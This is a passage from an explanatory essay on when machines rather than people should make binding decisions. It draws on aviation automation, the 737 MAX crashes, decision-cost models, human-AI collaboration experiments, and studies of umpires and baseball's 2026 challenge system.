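Pilots can still override the system, according to Defence Blog, a military news site. Under the Air Force's design requirements, published by Air Combat Command, it should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. It therefore leaves pilots free to fly low and dive steeply, and takes control only when they have almost no time left to avoid a crash. Its first save came within weeks, when it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing dive a split second before impact, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In a later case described by Edwards Air Force Base, the system flew an aircraft away from the ground after its student pilot fainted and could not have responded to a warning.

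According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. These organisations developed or built the system, and their figures don't include unnecessary activations. Still, when an unconscious pilot survives a dive, the survival is hard to explain without the system. The laboratory also says that crashes into the ground account for 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, though the 98% describes the system's capability, not a count of crashes avoided.

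### Cars that brake by themselves

Automatic emergency braking follows similar steps on the road. Sensors watch for danger, such as a car ahead slowing sharply, and the computer checks whether the driver is already braking. If the driver isn't, the car can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare these two responses. Let *d* be the probability that the computer detects the danger, *n* the probability that it correctly sees that the driver isn't braking, and *r* the probability that the driver reacts properly to a warning. Then:

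- a warning prevents the crash with probability *d* × *n* × *r*
- automatic braking prevents it with probability *d* × *n*

If *d* is 95%, *n* is 98% and *r* is 70%, the warning prevents about 65% of crashes and automatic braking about 93%. Under these assumptions, automatic braking can never prevent fewer crashes than the warning, because it doesn't depend on the driver.

False alarms are equally likely whether a system warns the driver or brakes by itself, but an unnecessary warning is mainly annoying, while unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision. One remedy is to wait for more data before acting. A system that brakes by itself can wait longer to make sure the danger is real, because it doesn't have to leave the driver time to respond.

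Crash records support the model's conclusion about which design prevents more crashes. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without these systems. Cars with warnings alone ran into the vehicle in front 27% less often, and cars with both warnings and automatic braking did so 50% less often. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 20% and 56%. Automatic braking had a larger advantage in the injury crashes, so its benefit isn't limited to minor collisions. Buyers of well-equipped cars may drive differently, and Cicchino's statistical adjustments could only partly correct for that, but it is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

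### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. This tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. Like the F-16 system, MCAS was inactive in routine flying but acted without the pilots' approval in what its designers considered a dangerous condition.

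In October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave readings about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The crew corrected it more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 another false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died. Investigators found that faults in maintenance and in the crew's response also contributed to the first crash.

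Pilots could stop MCAS by switching off the motor that moved the tail. Another crew had done this on the same Lion Air plane a day earlier and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the crew of Flight 610 never worked out what was happening. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They apparently turned the motor back on, which let MCAS act again.

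On both flights, the false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column. The warning was distracting, but a crew could keep flying despite it. The danger came from a system that moved the tail in response to the same false reading. This is a much deadlier form of the asymmetry that Inagaki and Sheridan describe.

| | F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Automatic emergency braking | MCAS in 2018 |
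|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Impact is imminent and the pilot hasn't pulled up | A crash is close and the driver isn't braking | One sensor shows the nose too high |
| Effect of a false alarm | An unwanted climb | Sudden braking, with a risk from behind | A push towards the ground |
| If the person resists | The pilot can override it | The driver can usually override it | It pauses, then pushes again |

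Relying on one sensor was a serious mistake, but a second sensor would not have removed the other differences between MCAS and systems like the F-16's or emergency braking. Those systems check what the person is doing and act when that person has failed to respond, while MCAS kept acting against pilots who were awake and trying to counter it. A false alarm from the F-16 system also moves the aircraft away from the ground, so the pilot normally survives and can correct the error. When MCAS activated in error, it repeatedly pushed the nose down, the most dangerous direction, at low altitude.

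The repair left MCAS able to act without the pilots' approval but limited its power. US regulators cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020 with new software that compared two sensors and stayed off if they disagreed. It could push the nose down only once each time the sensors showed the nose too high, and never so far that the pilots couldn't counter it by pulling back on the column.

Some grave decisions can't meet such conditions. An air-defence battery may have only seconds to fire, but if its target turns out to be an airliner, a later override can't undo the shot. A court deciding on bail usually has hours or days, so lack of time doesn't justify making a machine's decision binding there, and the case for doing so has to depend on how well the machine predicts.

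## The case that stakes alone should not decide

Bail and air defence decisions both have high stakes, but air defence allows far less time. Some people conclude that the stakes are a poor guide to who should decide. They would ask whether people or machines are more accurate on that kind of case, how long a second opinion would take, and whether anyone could undo a mistake. On this view, high stakes are a reason to put more effort into a decision, but not a reason to prefer a person or a machine.

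### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a bank's program approves or blocks transfers and gets a share *m* of them wrong. A clerk can review each decision at a cost *c*, which leaves a share *h* wrong. (Here *h* is the error rate of the program and the clerk together, not of the clerk alone.) If every error loses the same sum *S*, the program alone loses *mS* per transfer on average, and the program with review costs *hS* + *c*. Review therefore pays only if

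(*m* − *h*) × *S* > *c*

Suppose the program is wrong 4% of the time, review by a clerk brings that down to 3%, and each review costs €20. A review then saves, on average, 1% of the loss an error would cause, so it pays when that loss is more than €2,000. If the clerk's changes instead raise the error rate to 5%, review adds to the average loss and never pays, however high the stakes.

| Loss from an error | Program alone | With review, *h* = 3% | With review, *h* = 5% |
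|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | €20 | €35 | €45 |
| €2,000 | €80 | €80 | €120 |
| €100,000 | €4,000 | €3,020 | €5,020 |

With the better clerk, the bank should let the program decide small transfers and have the clerk review large ones, which is a decreasing-authority design. With the worse clerk, the program should decide everything, because the clerk's review does harm, and the most harm on the largest transfers. Higher stakes make the choice between these arrangements matter more, but they don't make a harmful review useful.

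The same algebra can produce a design in which machine authority grows with the stakes. Suppose a cashier misjudges 1% of banknotes by eye, a detector misjudges 0.1%, and each use of the detector costs 50 cents in time. The detector saves 0.9% of a note's value on average, so it is worth using on notes above about €56. The cashier should therefore judge the tens and twenties and leave the hundreds to the machine. In general, the more accurate decider should get only the high-stakes cases if it costs more to use, and all cases if it costs less.

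A reviewer can add errors by reversing correct decisions, as well as remove them by correcting wrong ones. A clerk who fixes 49% of the program's errors and wrongly reverses 1% of its correct decisions lowers the error rate from 4% to 3%. A clerk who fixes 25% and wrongly reverses just over 2% raises it to 5%. If the bank buys a program that is wrong only 0.4% of the time, there are 249 correct decisions for every wrong one, so even the better clerk, fixing and wrongly reversing decisions at the same rates, triples the error rate to 1.2%. This strengthens the case for machine authority as machines improve, at least against reviewers who may reverse any decision. It has less force against a reviewer who may step in only on easily checked facts, such as Meehl's broken leg.

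### Unequal mistakes

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a general test for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The test depends on how likely each is to miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how good or bad each possible outcome would be, and how common failures are.

The better choice also depends on how common the dangerous case is. In the gas company example, 20 of every 1,000 calls were about real leaks. If a missed leak is 50 times as bad as a wasted trip, the dispatchers' errors do as much harm as 150 wasted trips, and the program's do as much as 330. If only five calls in 1,000 were about real leaks, and the rates of misses and false alarms stayed the same, those figures would be about 114 for the dispatchers and 105 for the program. The program would then be the better choice, even though a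 missed leak would be just as dangerous as before.

If one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, there is reason to let a machine make binding decisions only in the direction where its mistakes do little harm. Its authority may then grow or shrink as the stakes rise. It grows, for example, if the machine may block a possibly lethal prescription but not write one, and shrinks if the machine may release people charged with minor offences but never detain anyone.

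The loss may also depend on who makes the error. Suppose we think failures caused by one shared flaw are 1.5 times as bad as the same number of unrelated human mistakes. Ignoring the burden of review, the machine is then preferable only if its error rate is below two-thirds of the human rate. This strengthens the case for shrinking machine authority as stakes rise, since simultaneous failures matter more in intensive care than in spam filtering.

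### Delay and repair

The formula treats the cost of review as fixed, but for a stroke patient the main harm from review is the delay. Suppose the expected harm from waiting is 1% of *S*. With the bank's figures, this would cancel the one-point gain in accuracy from the better reviewer, and review would not be worthwhile at any level of stakes. Urgency therefore strengthens the case for growing machine authority. Inagaki's time window is the extreme case, in which a person's answer is useless if it comes late.

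Because some actions are easier to reverse than others, it may help to divide a decision into steps. If a bank wrongly holds a €5,000 transfer overnight, the customer suffers perhaps €10 worth of inconvenience, but letting a fraudulent transfer through may lose the whole sum. By the threshold rule from the gas company, the program should hold the transfer whenever the chance of fraud is above about 0.2%. A clerk can then decide in the morning whether to release it.

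Both camps could accept this arrangement. The program's decision on a high-stakes transfer is binding, but only for one night, and a person makes the irreversible decision. The arrangement works because a harmless temporary step exists. Someone deciding whether to shoot at an unidentified aircraft may have no such step, since waiting could be as irreversible as firing.

### Accuracy that changes with severity

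So far *m* and *h* have stayed the same as the stakes rose. Each camp argues that they would change, and each argument justifies that camp's preferred design if the numbers are right. In the hypothetical figures below, the person works alone.

| | Error rate on ordinary cases | Error rate on grave cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Grave cases are unusual** | | |
| Machine | 2% | 10% |
| Person | 4% | 6% |
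| **Grave cases are stressful** | | |
| Machine | 5% | 5% |
| Person | 4% | 12% |

If the machine has seen few grave cases and handles them badly, its authority should shrink as the stakes rise. It should grow if pressure makes the person worse but doesn't affect the machine. Overall accuracy doesn't show which situation applies. If 980 of 1,000 cases are ordinary, then in the first situation the machine makes about 22 errors and the person about 40, even though the person is better at the 20 cases that could kill someone.

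### Sorting by confidence

Average error rates also don't show how likely a program is to be wrong on a particular case, which the program can often estimate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting the case.

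On a yes-or-no question, a classifier that can abstain answers when its probability of "yes" is close to zero or one and abstains in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which abstaining costs a fifth as much as an error, so the classifier should answer "yes" above 80%, "no" below 20%, and otherwise abstain. If an error loses €100, abstaining therefore costs €20. If the loss from an error rises to €2,000 and abstaining still costs €20, abstaining costs 1% as much as an error, and the classifier should answer only when it is more than 99% sure.

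Chow's rule seems to support shrinking machine authority, because the machine hands over more cases as the stakes rise. But that depends on treating the cost of handing over a case as fixed, however grave the case is, as though whoever received it would never make a mistake. Suppose the person would be wrong with probability *e*, and the program with probability *q*. The program should then hand over the case only if

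*q* − *e* > *c* / *S*

As *S* grows, the right side approaches zero, so the case should go to the person or the program, whichever is less likely to be wrong. If a person would be wrong 3% of the time and the program's 99% confidence is accurate, the program should keep the case even if a city depends on it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) makes the same point about uncertain cases, which are worth passing on only if the expert handles them better than the model does.

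Like the gas company's threshold, Chow's rule needs accurate estimates. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody has the exact probabilities the rule requires, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates are wrong. If the estimates are worst for rare, grave cases, that strengthens the case for keeping a person in charge of them.

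### Fact-checkers and radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested sorting by confidence in a fact-checking task. People recruited online judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus entries in a lottery that rewarded accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

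In the first round, 1,501 participants saw the AI's probability for every statement. They did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%. When it was 50%, for instance, a guess would be right half the time, but the participants were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have done better by copying the AI. The researchers then tried several arrangements on new participants.

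| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, who see its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than giving them all to people or the AI alone. Once the AI had decided the cases where its confidence was high, showing people its answers on the rest made almost no difference.

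In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how accurate decisions would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, using web search. The AI alone would be right 86.4% of the time. The best division of cases, with people deciding about one statement in seven, would raise this only to 86.7%. If people made every decision with the AI's help, accuracy would drop to 83.0%. The estimate assumes that people would react to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. If so, requiring a person's agreement in every case would now lower accuracy by more than three percentage points compared with the best division, while dropping people altogether would lower it by less than half a point.

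The participants were amateurs, but a related experiment with professionals had a similar result. In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, measured against the combined opinion of five senior specialists. Seeing its predictions still didn't improve their average performance. High-confidence predictions improved their performance, while uncertain ones made it worse.

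The radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight. They also treated it as independent evidence, although they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray. Given these habits, it was best to leave most patients to either the AI or an unassisted radiologist. (Whether hospitals can safely set aside scans in this way is a further question.)

The patients' clinical histories, which the AI did not have, did help the radiologists. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that people and an AI could estimate house prices better together than either could alone when the people also had a photograph of the house. This supports the argument from unseen facts, because a person who knows something relevant that the machine doesn't can make *h* lower than *m*. However, neither experiment compared grave cases with minor ones, so neither shows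 that people have more of this knowledge when the stakes are higher.

### When help makes people lazy

People tend to try less hard as a machine improves. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes a model by the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans in which an employer can give the final decision to an employee or to an AI, and the employee can work to learn more about the case. The AI's choices may match the employer's wishes more closely, but an employee with less say has less reason to work. An employer who needs the employee's effort may therefore do better to leave the decision with the employee, and even to use a less reliable AI.

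Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, in an experiment that Collins (2024) describes in *Human-AI collaboration*. According to Ethan Mollick's summary, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none.

The fact-checkers showed a milder version of the same behaviour. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it rated it as equally likely to be true or false. But Agarwal and colleagues found that this reduced effort made people's own judgement only slightly worse, and that most of the lost accuracy came from overconfidence in that judgement.

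Falling effort is therefore a reason against using a person as a backstop, but it doesn't settle whether the person or the machine should decide. An employer can restore the person's motivation by giving them real authority, or can stop paying a reviewer who no longer finds anything. The choice depends on whether the machine is clearly better than a proficient person, which is the human-factors researchers' threshold.

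### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines whether people and AI do better together. It is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, covering 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two combined. Because the tasks were scored differently, the researchers expressed each result as an effect size called *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

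Combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The average conceals a sharp division:

- where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46)
- where the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54)

One set of experiments in the review used the same procedure on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone offers the plausible but unconfirmed explanation that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

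In over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are mainly about advisory machines. They suggest that when the machine is more accurate than the person, limiting it to advice usually loses some of that accuracy. The baseline is slightly unfair to human-AI combinations, because picking the better of the two solo scores after the fact rewards good luck. But luck would push both figures down, so it can't explain why one of them is well above zero. A bigger limitation is that these standardised scores don't separate serious errors from trivial ones.

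Much of this evidence predates modern chatbots, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same loss in newer experiments that used only generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from just 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents did most of the searching and reading for this update, with small checks by the researchers, so some errors in the data are likely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review's studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss, which had given some reason to think the problem was fading. Still, better AI has evidently not been enough to make joint decisions better than those of the best single decider.

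The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the fact-checking experiment. This finding is exploratory, and there may be no general method for combining judgements. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules for turning several deciders' probabilities into one yes-or-no answer. It proves that any rule guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate decider must essentially always follow the same decider, except that it may follow another who is completely certain. An organisation can do better than that only if it knows something about who tends to be wrong, and when.

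### Sixty cases without a failure

It is hardest to find out whether a machine decides better than a person when the decisions are grave, because grave decisions are rare. Suppose a hospital tests a program on 60 severe cases and it makes no mistakes. If the cases are independent, a program with a true error rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^60 chance of a perfect score, which is 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. The 95% upper bound on the program's error rate is therefore about 4.9%, so the test doesn't show that the program is better than a doctor who is wrong 3% of the time.

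To bring the bound below 3%, the program would need to handle 99 severe cases in a row without a mistake. A hospital that sees one such case a week would need almost two years to collect them. A program with a true error rate of 2%, lower than the doctor's, would have only about a 14% chance of getting through all 99 without an error, so a test strict enough to keep out bad programs would also keep out many good ones.

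This helps the side that would leave grave decisions to people only if those people have a better-established record, and often they don't. A doctor who has treated 60 such patients without a mistake has the same 5% upper bound on errors, and hospitals can't easily pool the records of different doctors, since one doctor's skill is little evidence of another's. Hospitals can, however, pool the results of a program they all use and run it on thousands of old or simulated cases. That helps the other side, as long as those cases resemble the ones it will be used on and the manufacturer doesn't change the program after the test.

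Defenders of rules based on stakes can reply that lawmakers rarely know *m* or *h*, but they can see that a prison sentence is serious. A law can require a judge for every sentence but can hardly require one "whenever judges are more accurate". This is a good reason to use stakes as a provisional rule while the evidence is poor, but a weaker reason to keep the rule after someone has measured the difference between *m* and *h*. Measuring that difference is more worthwhile when the decision is more serious.

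## Do officials judge better when a call matters more?

Courts and hospitals often can't tell which of their decisions were wrong, so it is hard to learn from them whether people become more or less accurate as the stakes rise. Sport is easier to study because tracking cameras record where the ball went on every call, including those nobody disputed, which lets researchers compare officials' decisions with the right answer.

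Much of the evidence comes from baseball. When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a strike or a ball. A strike is a pitch that passes through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate, roughly from the batter's knees to the chest. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. An umpire makes about 120 of these calls in a game of around three hours.

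### What a call is worth

Archsmith, Heyes and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field*, measured a call's importance by how much it could change the result. Their measure, *leverage*, is the gap between the home team's chance of winning if the umpire calls a ball and its chance if the umpire calls a strike:

leverage = | P(home team wins, given "ball") − P(home team wins, given "strike") |

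To estimate these chances, they measured how often each situation in real games (the outs, runners on base, balls and strikes) led to each other situation, and how many runs scored along the way. They then simulated five million games and counted how often the home team won from each position.

A typical call changes the home team's chance of winning by about one percentage point, and only about one call in 100 changes it by eight points or more. An example of a typical call is one made when the home team is batting in the sixth inning of nine and leads by three runs. There are two outs, a runner is on third base, and the batter has two strikes and no balls.

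### Attention as a budget

The study covers about 3.2 million calls from 2008 to 2018, of which umpires got 84% right. Archsmith and colleagues compared calls within the same game, so differences between umpires, teams or ballparks can't explain the results. A call of average leverage was right about half a percentage point more often than one with no leverage. If accuracy keeps rising at the same rate as leverage increases, a call worth eight points would be right about three percentage points more often.

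But umpires did worse when they had already made important calls in the same half-inning (one team's turn at batting), and when more were likely to follow. When an average amount of leverage was still to come, accuracy was about 0.6 points lower, enough to cancel the gain from the average call's own importance. Archsmith and colleagues conclude that umpires have limited attention and save some for later. The effect of earlier calls disappeared after the break of about two minutes between half-innings.

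The extra care was weakest at the end of the game, even though a single late call can settle a close one. The effect of leverage in the ninth inning was only about 30% of its size in the third, possibly because umpires were tired.

It isn't clear that concentration explains even the half-point gain. The researchers did not control for the count (the number of balls and strikes so far) because it helps determine leverage. But the count also affects how hard the calls are. With two strikes, pitchers often aim outside the zone and batters swing at anything close, so many of the pitches left for the umpire are obvious balls. According to Baseball Prospectus figures for 2010 to 2015, umpires were right on 86% of first pitches and on 89% to 94% of pitches with two strikes. Calls that can end a batter's turn also tend to have more leverage, so easier pitches could account for some or all of the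 gain.

Other research is mixed. A study of star pitchers summarised on The Society Pages, a sociology site, found that the importance of the situation made no difference to bad calls. The University of Akron's *Not just in baseball* reports research in which umpires made fewer "make-up calls", which favour a side the umpire has just wronged, when more was at stake. If umpires do judge better under pressure, the improvement is small, but none of this evidence suggests that they judge much worse.

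### Reluctance to call strike three

High stakes may also change which mistakes people make. Green and Daniels (2014), in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, examined just over a million calls by 75 umpires from 2009 to 2011. They looked at borderline pitches, which umpires call strikes half the time when little depends on the call. For pitches in the same places, the share called strikes fell to 31% when the batter already had two strikes and rose to 58% when he had three balls. Both shifts tend to prolong the batter's turn.

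Green and Daniels estimated that the average umpire had to be 64% sure a pitch was a strike before calling strike three even half the time, and that the least biased umpire had to be 55% sure. The biases they found changed about 1% of calls. Almost once a game, a batter who should have struck out got another chance.

To see how reluctance differs from attention, suppose 1,000 pitches arrive at the edge of the zone and all look the same to the umpire, who is in effect guessing. The 50% and 31% in the table are the rates Green and Daniels found, and the other numbers are invented.

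| | Strikes called balls | Balls called strikes | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Half the pitches are really strikes** | | | |
| Umpire calls 50% strikes | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Umpire calls 31% strikes | 345 | 155 | 500 |
| Umpire looks harder and gets 60% right | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| **A fifth of the pitches are really strikes** | | | |
| Umpire calls 50% strikes | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Umpire calls 31% strikes | 138 | 248 | 386 |

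When half the pitches are strikes, an umpire who is reluctant to call strikes makes more of one kind of mistake and fewer of the other, so the total stays at 500. Closer attention reduces both kinds. But when only a fifth of the pitches are strikes, leaning towards "ball" also lowers the total, so an umpire who leans that way may simply be making the call that is more likely to be right.

Guy Molyneux, a pollster who writes about baseball, argued in Baseball Prospectus that this is what umpires do. When the batter has two strikes and no balls, only 9% of the pitches the umpire has to call are really strikes. Umpires get 94% of these calls right. Molyneux estimates that they would get only about 85% right if they judged these pitches as they judge the first pitch of a turn at bat. He also points out that the strike zone umpires call is already smaller after one strike, when another strike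 can't end the turn.

Green and Daniels' own figures also fit poorly with the idea that umpires are reluctant to end a batter's turn. With three balls and two strikes, either call ends the turn, so a wish to prolong it gives the umpire no reason to favor one call over the other. Yet the chance of a strike call on a borderline pitch falls by about 13 percentage points. Perhaps umpires dislike calling a batter out more than they dislike awarding a walk, but that is a narrower claim. Gelman (2017), in *Chris Moore, Guy Molyneux, Etan Green, and David Daniels on Bayesian umpires*, reports that Green and Daniels concluded in later work that umpires' decisions approximate Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining new evidence with prior odds.

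Favoring the more likely answer reduces the total number of errors, but not every kind of error. With two strikes and no balls, umpires missed 37% of the true strikes, compared with 13% on first pitches. A person who only wants to be right as often as possible will lean against whatever is rare. This does little harm in baseball, but the same logic would lead the gas company's dispatchers to ignore every call.

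Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, used 4.1 million calls from 2015 to 2026 to measure where umpires draw the line between balls and strikes, and how sharply their calls change from one to the other at that line. Leaning toward one call, whatever the cause, moves the line, while better attention should make the change sharper. In 2026, when players could first ask a camera system to overrule a call, umpires moved the line inward by more than the earlier trend predicted, but sharpness continued its earlier trend. The league also changed its official zone that year, so the threat of correction may not be the only cause of the shift.

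### When a machine can overrule the official

Tennis made a similar change in 2006, when many tournaments began to let players challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that shows where the ball landed with a reported average error of 3.6 millimetres. Some tournaments had recorded bounces with Hawk-Eye before they allowed challenges, so Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, could compare 109 men's matches without challenges with 589 that had them. They worked out the officials' original calls from Hawk-Eye's records, the list of challenges and the course of each point, and checked their method against video.

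The possibility of a challenge raised the stakes for the officials, because a crowd could now see their mistakes on a big screen. Officials began to call more of the closest balls in:

- When a ball landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%.
- When it landed up to 20 millimetres inside, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

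A likely reason is that a mistaken "out" is more awkward to correct. If an official wrongly lets play continue, reversing the call usually settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so the umpire in charge must decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

Patterns within matches support this interpretation. After Hawk-Eye reversed a call, officials tended to avoid the same kind of mistake on later close balls, and reacted more strongly after a mistaken "out". The size of the overall shift is less certain. When Almog and colleagues used only tournaments they observed both with and without challenges, the estimate shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant.

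Officials don't seem to have become less careful when a machine could catch their mistakes. On balls within 100 millimetres of the line, their original error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower when calls could be challenged, though this drop could be due to chance. The improvement was larger on ordinary shots (2.3 percentage points, borderline significant) and absent on serves, which are much faster. On serves within 20 millimetres of the line, the error rate was 7.3 percentage points higher. Trying harder may help only when the ball is slow enough for officials to see more.

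In the raw counts, mistaken "in" calls rose from 5.6 to 6.2 per 100 balls within 100 millimetres of the line, while mistaken "out" calls fell from 8.3 to 6.3. Officials made fewer errors overall, before any correction. But their calls would have done more harm than before if a mistaken "in" were more than about three and a half times as bad as a mistaken "out". The two mistakes are about equally bad for a tennis player, but few courts or hospitals would consider their own two kinds of error equally bad.

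The shift towards "in" looks smaller from the quarter-finals onwards than in earlier rounds, but organisers give the later matches to better officials, so the comparison can't show whether skill or stakes explains the difference. Baseball's league may choose its officials differently. Green and Daniels found that it tended to pick the most consistent umpires for big games, not the most accurate, according to a report carried by the public radio station WRVO (2014).

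### Courts, clinics and war

Officials have good conditions for learning because they decide often, apply a fixed rule and can soon find out whether they were right. Even their most important calls seldom change a team's chance of winning by more than a few percentage points. People who make rarer and more serious decisions may well do worse as a result.

Judges get much poorer feedback than tennis officials do. As Almog and colleagues note, nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have returned to court if released. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may read about it in the newspaper, but a needless detention produces no such report. If judges behave like tennis officials, they will detain too many people to avoid the mistake that can embarrass them, though this prediction is extrapolated from tennis. Judges can also reasonably dispute a risk score, which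 is much less reliable than Hawk-Eye and may leave out something they know.

Doctors may lean towards acting because a missed illness is usually worse than a false alarm. Almog and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, which found that less skilled radiologists were more likely to diagnose pneumonia in healthy patients. This can be sensible, since a doctor who often can't tell whether a patient is ill has more reason to guard against missing an illness.

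The finding about limited attention probably applies to a doctor reading a long queue of scans, although Archsmith told Maryland Today (*MLB Umpires Save Energy for the Hard Calls*) that other professions need further research. The baseball study doesn't establish that giving the minor cases to a machine would leave the doctor more attention for the grave ones. It measured an umpire's earlier burden by adding up the leverage of past calls, and minor calls add almost nothing to that sum. On this evidence, a short break may help the doctor more than removing the minor cases.

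The finding most relevant to war may be about time pressure. On about 2% of pitches, a baseball umpire must call instantly so that the catcher knows whether to try to throw out a runner. Green and Daniels found that umpires' reluctance to call strike three was even stronger on these pitches. People who have little time to look may rely more on what they expect to see. An umpire's expectations come from many thousands of pitches, but an air-defence crew may never have faced a real attack. A crew briefed to expect missiles may be more likely to mistake an airliner for one.

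## Who gets the last word on the calls that decide a match?

Officials judge important calls about as well as ordinary ones, so mistakes still decide some matches. Sports organisers have tried to prevent this by giving machines one of four roles, which differ in when the machine's answer counts and whether an official may reject it.

| System | Who decides first | When the machine's output counts | Who can reject it |
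|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic line calling in tennis; Korean baseball | The machine | On every ball or pitch | Nobody, unless the system fails |
| Major League Baseball since 2026 | The umpire | When a player challenges the call | Nobody |
| Goal-line technology in football | The machine, for this one question | When the ball may have crossed the goal line | In practice, nobody |
| Video review in football | The referee | When a video official sees a clear error in a major decision | The referee |

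In tennis, a recorded voice calls the ball out as soon as the cameras show that it has landed outside the line. The men's tour made this standard in 2025, and Wimbledon replaced its line judges the same year. The Korean baseball league has used cameras to call every ball and strike since 2024. The umpire hears the computer's call through an earpiece and announces it.

Even that arrangement depends on a person to announce the computer's calls. In a Korean game in April 2024, the computer called a pitch a strike but the umpire announced a ball. By the time the fielding team noticed the difference on its tablet, it was too late to appeal. Television microphones then picked up the umpires agreeing to blame the machine, and the league dismissed one of them.

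Letting the machine make every call ignores the stakes. That makes sense if the machine is more accurate and an extra ruling takes almost no time or effort, but ABC7's *MLB 2026* (2026) gives reasons why American baseball doesn't do it. The league had tried both full automation and challenges in the minor leagues, where players and fans preferred challenges. Challenges also preserve the catcher's skill of catching a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike. ABC7 adds that the cameras' margin of error, about a sixth of an inch, is larger than some of the mistakes they correct. The machine may be wrong on those pitches, though it applies the same measurement to both teams.

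### Baseball's first season of challenges

In the American system, the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the umpire's call by tapping his head within about two seconds, without help from the bench. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, the league's statistics page, the machine's strike zone is as wide as home plate and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the machine confirms the umpire's call. A team that has run out gets one more for each extra inning.

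In the 2026 regular season, players made 10,557 challenges, a little over four a game, and the machine overturned 5,686 calls. These totals and the season's success rates come from the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Blum's *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason* (2026) gives figures for the first two playoff rounds.

| | Challenges | Overturned |
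|---|---|---|
| **Regular season** | 10,557 | 54% |
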